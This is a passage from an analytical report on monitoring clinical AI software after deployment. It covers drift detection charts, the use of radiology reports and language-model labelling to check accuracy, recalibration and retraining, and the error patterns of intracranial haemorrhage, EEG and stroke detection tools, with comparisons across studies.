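- If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
- If it rises above a preset limit, sound the alarm.

For a patient with a 10% expected chance of an alert, an alert adds 0.60 to the score and its absence subtracts 0.10. For an older patient with a 30% chance, an alert adds 0.43, because it is less surprising, and its absence subtracts 0.26. While the software behaves as it did at baseline, the small subtractions outweigh the additions and the score keeps returning to zero. If the odds of an alert have doubled, the score climbs. A separate chart tests for a halving of the odds.

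The limit determines how often the chart gives a false alarm. Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 series in which nothing changed and chose the limit that only about 5% of them crossed. They then ran the charts on two commercial products at one trust. Three findings from one product and one from the other crossed a limit. Nobody compared these signals with the patients' true diagnoses. Each of the many charts had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so some of the signals may have been due to chance.

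Software that outputs probabilities can also be monitored for changes in its confidence. Guan and Zhou measured confidence by averaging the distance of the tumour probabilities from 0.5 and doubling the result, which gives 0 if every probability is 0.5 and 1 if every probability is 0 or 1. This index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where accuracy collapsed and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 where accuracy held up. It therefore did better than the input tests and, like them, did not require the correct answers.

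However, a model can be wrong with high confidence. If a change in image processing made small bleeds look like normal brain tissue, the model would confidently give them low scores, and average confidence could rise as sensitivity fell. Average confidence also depends on the mix of patients. Exactly half the patches in each batch showed tumour, but in an emergency department the share of scans that show bleeds, including faint ones that get middling scores, varies with the season and the referral pattern.

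### Using radiologists' reports as labels

Radiologists still read and report every scan that triage software processes. Their reports can be used to check the software's accuracy, but they are written in free text, and paying someone to read thousands of them is expensive, so a language model can read them instead.

Carey's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* describes a trial of this idea by Baylor College of Medicine and the Radiology Partners Research Institute. It used data from 37 American practices that run Aidoc's bleed-detection software, which flagged 13,569 of 332,809 head scans over six months. The researchers selected 200 flagged scans at random for radiologists to review, and ChatGPT-4 Turbo classified the corresponding reports. It matched the radiologists' verdict on all but one. In that case, the bleed appeared in the body of the report, but the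 language model had processed only the closing summary.

A report can be wrong even when it is read almost perfectly. The radiologists who wrote the original reports missed seven bleeds that the software flagged, so monitoring based on those reports would count seven correct alerts as false alarms. In another case, a radiologist accepted a false alert and repeated the error in the report, so monitoring would count the alert as correct. All 200 scans had an alert, so the comparison did not test how well the method would count bleeds that the software missed.

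*Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024), a conference abstract, reports both the sensitivity and specificity of an ICH tool monitored using a language model. The tool's sensitivity was 92.2% (95% confidence interval 91.2% to 93.2%), consistent with the 93.6% (86.6% to 97.6%) found in the study behind its FDA clearance. The new interval is less than a fifth as wide because automatic labelling covered many more scans.

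Large numbers also make it possible to look at groups of patients separately. The tool's sensitivity was lowest in outpatients, at 87.4%, but the interval (76.8% to 95.5%) is too wide to be sure that it was lower there. A second tool, for blood clots in the lungs, found 77.5% of cases in outpatients. Outpatients often wait longest for their scans to be read, so they have the most to gain from a correct alert.

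Agreement between software and clinicians can also change because the clinicians' behaviour changes. In the FAMOS study, four readers at each of two trusts accepted or rejected the software's findings on 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement stayed level at one trust, but at the other the fitted probability of acceptance rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last, although the software was the same throughout. A hospital that measured the software only by how often staff agreed with it would have recorded an improvement. The readers may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped checking, and Luis and colleagues could not tell which without the true diagnoses.

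### How long a fall in sensitivity takes to show

The most reliable check uses cases where the correct answer is known independently of both the software and the first report. For a bleed, that answer usually comes from a second expert reading or a follow-up scan. For an artery, a catheter angiogram shows within hours whether it is blocked, but only some patients are sent for one. Forecasts take longer to check, so Feng and colleagues suggest watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

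Even with perfect information, it takes time to distinguish a fall in accuracy from chance variation. Suppose software finds 90% of bleeds and its sensitivity then falls to 80%. Among *n* confirmed bleeds, the standard error of a sensitivity of 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1/*n*), or 0.3/√*n*. A common rule for control charts is to react when a result lies three standard errors from its expected value. Three standard errors are 0.9/√*n*, which equals the fall of 0.1 when *n* is 81. The table shows the same calculation for other falls.

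| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed bleeds needed | Time at 100 bleeds a month | Time at 10 bleeds a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 324 | over 3 months | 2 years 8 months |
| 80% | 81 | under 1 month | 8 months |
| 70% | about 20 | 6 days | 2 months |

These times are optimistic. With exactly 81 bleeds, the observed sensitivity will fall short of the limit about half the time by chance. To have a 90% chance of detecting the fall to 80%, the hospital would need about 200 bleeds, which would take the large hospital two months to collect and the small one 20 months. By then the manufacturer may have released a new version, and the count would have to start again.

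A CUSUM chart can shorten the wait because it updates a running score after each bleed and doesn't need a complete batch. If it tests for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, each missed bleed adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, to the score, and each detected bleed subtracts 0.12. With a limit of 3, seven misses among 22 consecutive bleeds would set off the alarm, compared with the two or three misses expected at 90% sensitivity. A lower limit would react sooner but raise more false alarms.

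Small hospitals can also pool their results. Ten hospitals with 10 bleeds a month each would reach 81 in under a month if they all run the same version. Pooling works for detecting a fault in the product, such as a bad update. If the fault is in only one hospital's scanner, the results from the other nine make it harder to detect.

All of this assumes that the hospital counts misses, which occur only on scans without an alert. Alerts are few and easy to find, but reviewing them alone would barely reveal a fall in sensitivity. With 100 bleeds and 18 false alarms, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% lowers the positive predictive value only from 83% to 82%. Re-reading a random sample of the other scans can find misses, but it is slow. In the invented hospital, 15 of the 897 scans without an alert contained a bleed, so a radiologist who re-read 100 of them would expect to find one or two.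 Automated reading of all the reports takes much less work, but it can't find bleeds that both the software and the radiologist missed.

### A test of drift-triggered updating in seven hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues ran the largest experiment in this report on both detecting and correcting drift. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Each day, their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, using laboratory tests, imaging reports and administrative data. They trained it on data up to 2018 and then simulated its use in 2019 and 2020.

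The detector applied MMD to the outputs of a model trained on the older data, not to the raw records, which makes it less likely to react to changes that don't affect those outputs. In earlier trials with artificial shifts, this combination had performed better than several alternatives. The detector compared patients from a moving 14-day window with the reference and didn't need to know who had died.

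It found shifts between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and after one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. A switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two other hospitals produced no detectable shift. Subasri and colleagues also found no shift when they treated the pandemic as a single period, but the moving window detected a change in April 2020, during the first wave.

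Some of the loss of performance was concentrated in small groups of patients. After the change in BNP testing, the AUROC fell by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 among those with respiratory disease.

Subasri and colleagues then used the detector to trigger updates. When the probability of seeing such a difference by chance fell below 1%, they trained the model further on the previous 60 days of data. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over leaving the model locked during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. The original model's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups with reported results. If updating had brought it to 0.87, the locked model would have been at 0.43, worse than guessing. The figure may be a misprint, and until someone has checked it, the study supports the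 claim that updating helps but not the size of the gain.

The deployment was also simulated, so no clinician acted on the predictions and they could not affect treatment or outcomes. Subasri and colleagues tested many combinations of window length, trigger and training time, and they caution that another hospital would have to find its own combination. The detector worked without labels, but updating the model required them because further training uses data on which patients died.

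### Finding the cause

When an alarm shows that something has changed, the hospital needs to find the cause before anyone alters the model, because the cause may have nothing to do with the model. Feng and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect diagram, a standard tool in hospital quality work, with branches for changes in the patients, the inputs and the relation between inputs and outcome. They also suggest that monitoring teams subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists, where staff often announce new scanners or treatment policies in advance.

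Technical faults are a sensible first thing to check. If one scanner stops sending images to the software, the number of alerts falls, and retraining will not fix this. In the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, missing and late inputs were more closely associated with poor calibration than changes in the patients were. Splitting results by scanner, ward and time of day narrows the search. In the trial with the 37 practices, the odds of a false alarm were about seven times higher on Philips scanners than on GE scanners, after adjustment for other factors.

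It is harder to tell a change in the images from a change in how many patients are ill, because both alter the distribution of scores. Checking the scores of confirmed bleeds and confirmed normal scans separately can help. Under pure prevalence shift, the scans within each group look the same as before, so they should get the same range of scores. If a new scanner is responsible, the scores within one or both groups will have changed. A few dozen confirmed cases of each kind can be enough to reveal a large change.

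### Changing the threshold and recalibrating

When the scores have shifted but still rank patients well, changing the alert threshold may be enough. For example, if a scanner update raises every score slightly, raising the threshold by the same amount restores the old balance between misses and false alarms. The hospital usually has to ask the manufacturer to change the threshold.

Recalibration corrects a model's predicted probabilities. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies it by one number and adds another, both estimated from recent patients with known outcomes. Kopanitsa's system A, which warned of deterioration on wards, had a calibration slope of 0.71 in its later period. If that were its only calibration error, multiplying its log-odds by 0.71 would change a predicted risk of 90% to 83% and one of 10% to 17%. Because Platt scaling estimates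 only two numbers, it needs far less data than retraining. But it doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk, so the AUROC would stay at its reduced value of 0.78.

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can do more damage than the shift itself. Luis and colleagues cite unsupervised prediction alignment, a method by Roschewitz and colleagues that detects changes in how images are acquired from changes in the distribution of a model's predictions, then maps the new scores back onto the old distribution. It requires no diagnoses, so a hospital could apply it immediately after replacing a scanner. This correction is reasonable if the patient population has not changed, because the scores should then have the same distribution as before.

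Now suppose the scanner is unchanged but the invented hospital becomes a trauma centre, and the share of scans with a bleed doubles from 10% to 20%. The software still has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%. Among 1,000 scans, it correctly flags 170 of the 200 bleeds and raises 16 false alarms, for a total of 186 alerts. An automatic correction that restored the old alert rate would allow only 103. Even if all of those were right, the correction would increase the number of missed bleeds from 30 to at least 97.

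A hospital can also make the opposite mistake, assuming that more of its patients have bleeds when a new scanner has inflated the scores. It will then accept the extra alerts as real, and adjusting the stated probabilities for a higher prevalence will exaggerate them further. Any automatic correction depends on an assumption about what has changed, and someone should test that assumption on confirmed cases before switching the correction on.

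### Retraining, and what an update can break

If the relation between scan and correct answer has changed, or the model has become worse at ranking cases, it needs to learn from new data. Feng and colleagues order the options by complexity. After recalibration, the simplest are to combine the old model's score with a few other variables or to retrain only the final layer of a neural network. The most complex is to train a new model from scratch. More complex updates can correct more complicated problems, but they are also more likely to learn chance patterns in a small data set, and hospitals collect new cases slowly.

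More training data doesn't always improve a model. Subasri and colleagues found that the more they trained their model on patients from community hospitals, the worse it performed at academic ones. Training on patients from all seven hospitals improved results at both kinds, but a model trained first on community patients performed best at community hospitals.

Further training can also make a model worse at cases it used to handle well, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same set of internal numbers for all diseases, so adjusting them to fit recent cases can undo the settings that worked for older or rarer ones. Guan and colleagues point out that performance on rare conditions and small groups of patients is especially vulnerable. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing old cases into the new training data or freezing parts of the network.

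A higher average can hide such losses. Suppose the old version finds 85 of 100 bleeds and the new one finds 90. The new version may find all of the original 85 plus five more, or it may gain 12 and lose seven, and its sensitivity is 90% either way. In the second case, a radiologist who has learned over two years that the software reliably catches thin bleeds along the skull may keep trusting it on cases it now misses.

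The remedy is to run both versions on the same stored scans, including some old ones, and count how many results change in each direction, by type and size of bleed. Feng and colleagues add that the people who decide the correct answers should not see the software's output, because otherwise the new version is partly trained on the old one's mistakes.

If no repair is ready, the hospital has to restrict the software to the scanners or patients for which it still works, or switch it off. How safe this is depends on the software's role. When triage software is switched off, scans return to their usual order and a radiologist still reads them all. When autonomous software has replaced a human reading, clinicians must take over that work the same day, and the hospital may no longer employ enough of them.

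### Silent running, change control and current practice

Monitoring needs a baseline from the hospital's own patients. Manufacturers seldom share their training data, so Guan and Zhou recommend using local data from a period when the model performed as expected. A hospital can obtain such data before launch through silent running, in which the software processes live scans without showing clinicians its output, so it can't influence the reports or treatments against which staff judge it. Feng and colleagues discuss withholding predictions for randomly chosen patients after launch for the same reason, but this raises ethical questions once staff believe the alerts help.

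A three-month silent run at a hospital with 10 bleeds a month would include about 30 bleeds. If the software found 27 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%, which is far too wide to confirm the manufacturer's figure. The run would still reveal scans that never reach the software, late alerts and an alert rate far from the expected one.

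Most hospitals can't retrain a commercial product. In the United States, the manufacturer can retrain it without a new FDA submission if the change follows its predetermined change control plan. A plan for bleed-detection software could allow retraining on images from new scanners if each version passes a fixed test with no loss of sensitivity for small bleeds.

Such a plan could in principle cover the drift-triggered updates tried in Toronto, but only if the manufacturer can specify the trigger and the test beforehand. The hospital would still have to check the result, because an update that improves average performance across a manufacturer's customers may make the software worse at one of them. Feng and colleagues also see a conflict of interest when a company monitors its own product. They expect hospitals and manufacturers to share the work, with hospitals making local adjustments and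 manufacturers making the larger updates that need data from many sites.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives British hospitals more specific instructions. Each department should put a named person in charge of monitoring and have them report regularly to the clinical director. It should also keep an inventory of its software with current version numbers and installation dates. Since October 2024, the law has required this inventory for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, which include CT but not MRI scans. The College advises departments to list their other AI devices too.

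The College divides monitoring into people, process and product. A department should check whether staff use the software as intended, whether it processes all the relevant scans promptly, and whether it finds what it should. To judge the software's findings, the College prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the reference standard, but accepts radiologists' reports or follow-up imaging when neither is available. It also asks departments to track disagreements between software and staff, compare results across scanners, and monitor especially closely after any update. Departments should report adverse incidents to the regulator themselves, whether or not the manufacturer is involved.

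The College lets each department decide how often to check, depending on the device and its use. This is reasonable because case numbers vary so much, but it allows a small hospital to run an annual audit that has little chance of finding anything. Sharing audit results across NHS networks, as the College advises, would help, as would using its registry to find other departments with the same product.

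Practice lags behind this advice. Stanford HAI points out that without monitoring, clinicians must judge for themselves which outputs are reliable, and proposes comparing a product's answer on each scan with those of several other models. According to Luis and colleagues, hospitals often rely on informal complaints, occasional audits and incident reports, and many lack the staff and computer systems for anything more. One exception is the Mayo Clinic, which has described daily, weekly and annual checks of use, failures, data drift and staff feedback.

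There is even less evidence that monitoring protects patients. Feng and colleagues found very few evaluations of monitoring and updating methods on medical data, and most of those used simulations or a single private data set. The newer Toronto and FAMOS studies were also simulations. The platform used in the FAMOS project kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the second trust's input and output data were gone by the time the researchers came to extract them.

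## Types of error in software that looks for bleeding in the brain

Two programs that each find 85% of bleeds can fail very different patients. One might miss specks of blood that need no treatment, while the other misses large bleeds whenever a patient moves in the scanner. Besides misses and false alarms, errors on head scans include four other kinds:

- An error of location or type occurs when there is a bleed, but the software marks the wrong place, names the wrong kind of bleed or measures its size wrongly.
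- An error of confidence is a stated probability that is poorly calibrated.
- A hidden weakness is poor performance in one group of patients that a good average conceals.
- No output means that the software never received the scan or could not process it.

People can detect errors of confidence and hidden weaknesses only by comparing many patients. Software that looks for blocked arteries makes the same kinds of error. Language models can also invent or omit statements.

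Errors can also be random or systematic. A random error depends on something incidental, such as image noise or the angle of the head, so the software might well read a second scan of the same patient correctly. A systematic error comes from a feature that the software handles badly, and it recurs in every similar patient.

Suppose software misses 20% of small bleeds. If the misses are random, it will miss the bleed on two scans in a row in only 4% of patients (0.2 × 0.2). If the misses are systematic, so that it always fails in the same fifth of patients because their bleeds lie against bone, it will miss 20% however often they are scanned. But a radiologist can learn where systematic errors occur and look there.

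### Accuracy by type of bleeding

Doctors classify a bleed by where the blood collects. The blood may lie within the brain tissue or in the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled chambers. Subarachnoid blood spreads through the fluid on the brain's surface. Subdural blood lies just under the dura, the tough outer membrane, and epidural blood lies between the dura and the skull.

The study of Viz.ai ICH by Roshan and colleagues reports sensitivity for four of these types. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.0 of Aidoc's software on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 45 studies, gives pooled figures for commercial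 products. The table shows the sensitivities, with the number of bleeds in brackets.

| Location of the blood | Viz.ai ICH, Florida | Aidoc, Geneva | Commercial products, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tissue | 94% (136) | 88% (58) | 95% |
| Subdural | 83% (108) | 58% (65) | 84% |
| Subarachnoid | 79% (47) | 79% (70) | 84% |
| Ventricles | 44% (16) | not reported | 88% |
| Epidural | not reported | 88% (8) | 85% |
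| Several types at once | not reported | 98% (130) | not reported |

The Florida figures come from a random sample of the bleeds in that study. The software found 7 of the 16 ventricular bleeds (44%), but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. It found fresh ventricular bleeds more often (five of six) than older ones (two of nine).

Other studies found much higher figures. At Emory University, Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues measured 96.0% for ventricular bleeds in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*. These results come from a conference abstract, and they published the full article in 2026. In Korea, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage* that all four products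 flagged every scan with fresh blood in the ventricles, although there were only 17. The 44% therefore reflects old blood and small numbers more than the bleeds' location in the ventricles.

High figures also need careful interpretation. Ventricular blood, for example, often accompanies a bleed elsewhere, and an alert counts as correct whichever of the two triggered it. Pedrini and colleagues suggest that this is why Aidoc's software did so well on scans with several types of bleeding. Their subdural figure includes only scans with no other type of bleeding, which makes it a harder test and may partly explain why the figure is so low.

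Alhasan and colleagues describe epidural bleeding as the hardest type to detect, but this holds only for the research models in their analysis. Commercial products had slightly lower sensitivities for subdural and subarachnoid bleeding than for epidural bleeding. The 95% confidence interval for epidural bleeding runs from 73% to 96%, so the order is uncertain.

In Geneva, the software had an overall sensitivity of 84%, but it found 95% of cases with blood in several places and 69% of those with blood in one place.

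### Why software misses bleeds

A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the head absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units (HU). Water is 0, brain tissue about 35, fresh clotted blood about 60 to 80, and bone several hundred or more. Fresh blood therefore appears as a bright patch, but several things can weaken the contrast.

One reason the software misses bleeds is their small size. Each image is an average over the thickness of a slice. If blood at 65 HU fills only half of a 5-millimetre slice and brain tissue at 35 HU fills the rest, the spot measures 50 HU and looks much fainter. At Emory, the software found 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 millimetres and 75.2% of small ones. In Korea, the four products missed between 17% and 35% of small bleeds and none of the large ones. Kim and colleagues put the line between small and large at 10 cubic millimetres, but they must have meant cubic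 centimetres, since a bleed of 10 cubic millimetres would be less than 3 millimetres across.

Bleeds next to bone or dura are also easy to miss. A thin layer of blood against the skull can merge with the bright bone. The dura also forms two large folds, one between the halves of the brain and one above the cerebellum. These folds are brighter than brain tissue, so a thin layer of blood along them can look like a slightly thick fold. Of the 53 bleeds that the software missed in Geneva, 19 were fresh subdural bleeds 2 to 5 millimetres thick, mostly along these folds. At Emory, among bleeds outside the brain tissue, the software found 77% of those that lay only along the brain's outer surface and 93% of those that also reached a fold.

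Blood also fades on the scan as the clot breaks down, matching the brightness of brain tissue after days to weeks and later becoming darker. Sensitivity at Emory was 86.8% for fresh blood, 69.2% for blood of intermediate age and 66.8% for old blood. It was even lower for old subdural bleeds in the smaller studies, where the software detected three of nine in Florida and two of eight in Geneva.

These misses are largely systematic. Pedrini and colleagues note that other hospitals using the same software on different scanners found the same pattern, and conclude that the software causes it rather than the scanners.

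Software sometimes comes close to detecting a bleed that it misses. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025) shows examples in which the model marked regions of possible bleeding on scans that still counted as misses. A lower threshold might catch such cases but also raise more false alarms. It would do little to help detect old blood that is as bright as the surrounding brain.

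### What causes false alarms

Most false alarms come from other things in the head that look bright on the scan. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) examined 203 false alarms from the software RAPID ICH in a Danish emergency department. Thickened dura caused 35% of them, and dura caused the same share of the 101 false alarms in Geneva.

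Calcium deposits in the choroid plexus, the tissue that produces the fluid in the ventricles, caused another 29% of the false alarms in the Danish study. Calcium absorbs X-rays more strongly than blood, but averaging across the thickness of a slice can make it look like blood. If a deposit at 130 HU fills half of a slice and fluid near 0 HU fills the other half, the spot measures about 65 HU, the same as fresh blood. These deposits become more common with age, and half of the patients in the study were over 67. The deposits are permanent, so a patient who sets off a false alarm on one visit may well do so on the next.

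Tumours and the effects of earlier surgery caused 12% of the Danish false alarms. In Florida, meningiomas (tumours of the brain's membranes) caused 14%. Image artefacts, which include the bright streaks that dense bone or metal can produce, caused 16 of the false alarms in Geneva.

Software can raise a false alarm even when nothing in the image is unusually bright. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* examined 495 scans taken after a catheter procedure for stroke. The software raised false alarms on 46 of the 298 scans without a bleed (a specificity of 84.6%), mostly where dead brain tissue, which looks dark on CT, lay beside tissue or vessels of normal or slightly raised brightness. A stroke unit that scans many patients after treatment should therefore expect more false alarms than an emergency department using the same product.

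### Comparison with trainee radiologists

At night, the first person to read a head scan is often a resident, a doctor training in radiology. Antulov and colleagues had a first-year resident read the same 844 scans that RAPID ICH analyzed. Pedrini and colleagues used the preliminary reports that on-call residents had written during normal work, without seeing the software's results.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
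|---|---|---|---|
| RAPID ICH, Denmark | 87.3% | 74.0% | 21.3% |
| First-year resident, Denmark | 95.2% | 90.8% | 45.5% |
| Aidoc, Geneva | 84.0% | 94.4% | 73.2% |
| Residents on call, Geneva | 96.4% | 99.6% | 97.6% |

In Denmark, the resident missed three bleeds and the software missed eight, a difference that could be due to chance. The software also raised 203 false alarms to the resident's 72, and that difference is much too large to be due to chance. But the study tested only one resident, who had three months' training in neuroradiology and read the scans during regular working hours, so the result doesn't show how a tired resident would compare on a night shift.

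The Geneva study covered real working shifts, but its reference standard favoured the residents. A senior radiologist checked each resident's draft report, and the corrected version served as the reference standard. If both doctors missed a bleed, the resident's answer counted as correct.

Even so, the software flagged six of the 12 bleeds that the residents missed. If the residents had seen and believed those alerts, they would have found one more bleed for every 17 false alarms.

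### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Product | Scans with a bleed | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roshan and colleagues | Viz.ai ICH | about 390 of 4,203 | Neuroradiologists' reports | 85.3% | 98.3% |
| Chavoshi and colleagues | not named | 3,136 of 48,208 | Reports, read by a language model | 81.5% | 97.4% |
| Antulov and colleagues | RAPID ICH 1.0 | 63 of 844 | New reading by two neuroradiologists | 87.3% | 74.0% |
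| Pedrini and colleagues | Aidoc 1.0 | 331 of 2,153 | Senior radiologist's final report | 84.0% | 94.4% |
| Alhasan and colleagues | Various commercial products | pooled | Reports or expert consensus | 89.9% | 95.1% |

Differences between products can't explain all of this variation. Pedrini and colleagues list six studies of Aidoc's software, including their own, with sensitivities from 68% to 92%. The pooled figure from Alhasan and colleagues includes the Florida study, so it isn't independent of the rest of the table.

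Part of the variation comes from the reference standard. In the study of patients scanned after stroke treatment, routine reports omitted 16 of 197 bleeds, so a study that used such reports as its reference standard would score some of the software's results incorrectly.

At Emory, the language model GPT-4o labelled the scans by reading their reports, and in a test its labels had a specificity of 97%. At that rate, it would have wrongly labelled about 1,350 of the roughly 45,000 scans without a bleed as showing one. The study counted only about 580 misses by the detection software, so GPT-4o's real error rate must have been lower. But even a rate of 0.5% would have produced about 225 wrong labels, nearly all of which would count as misses by the software. The software's true sensitivity may therefore have been noticeably higher than 81.5%.

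Studies also differ in what they count as a bleed. Antulov and colleagues counted only findings brighter than 60 HU, which leaves out most old blood. The Florida and Emory studies included old blood, which lowers the sensitivity they measured by comparison.

Case mix can also affect measured performance. Antulov and colleagues suggest that RAPID ICH did better in some earlier studies because about half of the scans showed a bleed, compared with 7.5% in theirs. Prevalence alone doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, so spectrum bias is a more likely reason. Compared with scans from consecutive patients, balanced collections may contain clearer bleeds, and their normal scans may show fewer thick folds of dura and calcium deposits. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage*, Sachithananthan, Chitravanshi and colleagues (2026) systematically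 reviewed eight studies and judged most to be at high risk of bias because of how they selected patients.

Excluding scans from a study has a similar effect. Roshan and colleagues excluded no scans, and Antulov and colleagues excluded 4%. Chavoshi and colleagues excluded about 9% of scans, which showed uncertain cases or bleeding after surgery. Kim and colleagues excluded 179 of 615 scans (29%), including follow-up scans and those with metal artefacts or severe movement. A hospital can't exclude such scans from its daily work, so it should expect worse results than a study that excluded them.

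Performance also differs between software versions. In its FDA clearance, version 1.0 of RAPID ICH had a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 94.3%, while version 3.0 reached 96.8% and 100%. The Danish results are therefore weak evidence about the current product. But they were also well below the clearance figures for version 1.0, with a specificity 20 percentage points lower. Only differences in the patients, the images or the reference standard can explain that gap.

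The product studied by Chavoshi and colleagues had lower sensitivity in practice than in its FDA clearance (81.5% against 93.6%) but higher specificity (97.4% against 92.3%). They conclude that it did worse in practice, but this is true only of its sensitivity. Raising the alert threshold would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so the software had not necessarily become worse at distinguishing scans with a bleed from scans without one.

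### Errors that an accuracy figure leaves out

Most studies score each scan as a whole, so an alert counts as correct if there is blood anywhere in the head, even if the software marked a harmless calcium deposit instead of the bleed. A radiologist who looked only at the mark could dismiss the alert and miss the bleed.

Researchers can find such errors by requiring the software to draw a box around each bleed and name its type. One experimental model that did this, described in the review by Sachithananthan and colleagues, found 79% of ventricular bleeds and 71% of bleeds in the brain tissue, but only about 61% of subdural and subarachnoid bleeds and 45% of epidural ones.

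The software can also mismeasure the volume of a bleed, which doctors use to judge the patient's outlook and choose treatment. In the Korean comparison, the product that agreed best with neuroradiologists was off by less than 1 cubic centimetre on average (again assuming the printed unit is a mistake). But for individual patients, its errors typically ranged from 13 cubic centimetres too low to 12 too high, and the average bleed measured only 33 cubic centimetres.

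Software can rank patients well and still give probabilities that are badly wrong. Three of the Korean products gave probabilities, and all three had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Kim and colleagues calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a bleed, 0 for none), so lower is better. In analyses by type of bleed, one product scored 0.01 to 0.02 and another 0.15 to 0.16.

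A program would score 0.16 if it gave a 60% risk to every patient with a bleed and 40% to every patient without one. This ranks patients perfectly, but a clinician who read "40%" for a healthy patient would be needlessly worried. Bleeds appeared on 12% of the scans. A program that gave every patient a 12% risk would get a better, lower score of about 0.11, even though it would be useless for finding bleeds.

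Finally, the software may produce no result. Alhasan and colleagues give technical failure rates of 1.9% to 5.2% for 11 products. These figures are a rough guide, because it is unclear which studies they come from and the list seems to include one product twice under different names. At a failure rate of 4%, a hospital with 100 bleeds a month would have about four that the software never analysed.

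A processing failure is most dangerous when it looks like a negative result. At a Danish hospital, RAPID ICH sent marked images back to the archive when it suspected a bleed, and the researchers counted a scan without marked images as negative. A scan that the software had failed to process would have looked the same.

### Which errors change treatment

The largest bleeds need the fastest response, and software misses them least often. But a small bleed can be just as important. Doctors must rule out bleeding before they give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, because the drug could make a small bleed fatal. If a patient already takes a blood thinner, a thin subdural bleed may be a reason to reverse the drug at once. A faint trace of subarachnoid blood can be the first leak from an aneurysm that will burst again.

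Other misses are less urgent. An old subdural bleed may need surgery, but often not within the hour. After a minor head injury, a tiny bleed in a patient who takes no blood thinners may need only observation. Software that mainly misses these cases is safer than software with the same sensitivity that misses fresh blood on stroke patients' scans.

False alarms can also change treatment if someone acts before a radiologist has read the scan. Pedrini and colleagues warn that doctors might stop a patient's blood thinner or withhold a clot-dissolving drug from a patient who needs it. The Florida, Emory, Danish and Geneva studies measured detection and did not report how patients fared after an error, so they can't show how often any of this happens.

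### Seizure detection on EEG

EEG software makes the same kinds of error, but they are harder to count because a recording has no natural unit like a scan. Suppose software divides a day's recording into 8,640 windows of 10 seconds and wrongly marks 1% of those without a seizure. Its specificity is 99%, but it would raise about 86 false alarms a day for a patient without seizures. Researchers therefore usually report false alarms per hour, which here would be 3.6. Even at one false alarm every two hours per patient, a unit monitoring ten patients would get 120 a day, or one every 12 minutes.

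Sensitivity also depends on the unit counted. If a patient has one seizure of 10 minutes and nine of 20 seconds, and the software finds only the long one, its sensitivity is 10% when counted by seizure but 77% when counted by 10-second window, because the long seizure fills 60 of the 78 seizure windows. Studies can't be compared directly if they use different units or differ on how closely an alarm must match the start and end of a seizure.

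The correct answer is less certain on EEG than on a head scan. The two Danish neuroradiologists agreed in 842 of 844 scans on whether there was a bleed. Experts disagree about the rhythmic EEG patterns that many critically ill patients have, and no later test settles the question.

Suppose two experts each mark 20 seizures in a recording and agree on 15. If either expert's marks are taken as correct, the other has a sensitivity of 75% and five false alarms. Software with the same result would be no worse than a second expert, although its figures would look poor compared with those for bleed detection. A fair evaluation therefore has several experts mark the same recordings independently, and compares how often the software agrees with each expert to how often the experts agree with one another.

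## Use beyond the intended purpose in stroke software

An error of scope occurs when a clinician uses software's correct answer to one question to answer a different one that it was not built for. CINA LVO, for example, detects blocked arteries on CT angiography. According to *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow*, its intended use covers only the far end of the internal carotid artery, which carries blood from the neck to the front of the brain, and the nearest parts of the middle cerebral artery, which branches off it. If a patient has a clot in the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, the program is working as designed when it raises no alert, but a doctor who concludes from this that no artery is blocked has made an error of scope.

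Accuracy studies seldom reveal such errors because they usually test software on the task it was built for. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial products on 176 patients at a Korean hospital and counted only blockages in the arteries that the products cover. This is fair to the products, but doctors can't learn from the results how often unflagged patients have clots in other arteries.

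Clinicians can also infer too much from an alert. Of the 53 patients with a blocked artery in the Korean study, four had an old blockage and no new stroke. An alert for one of them would be correct, but it would not mean that the patient needed clot removal. The decision to remove a clot also depends on the treatment criteria, which changed for smaller arteries in 2025.

### The FDA's letter of 2022

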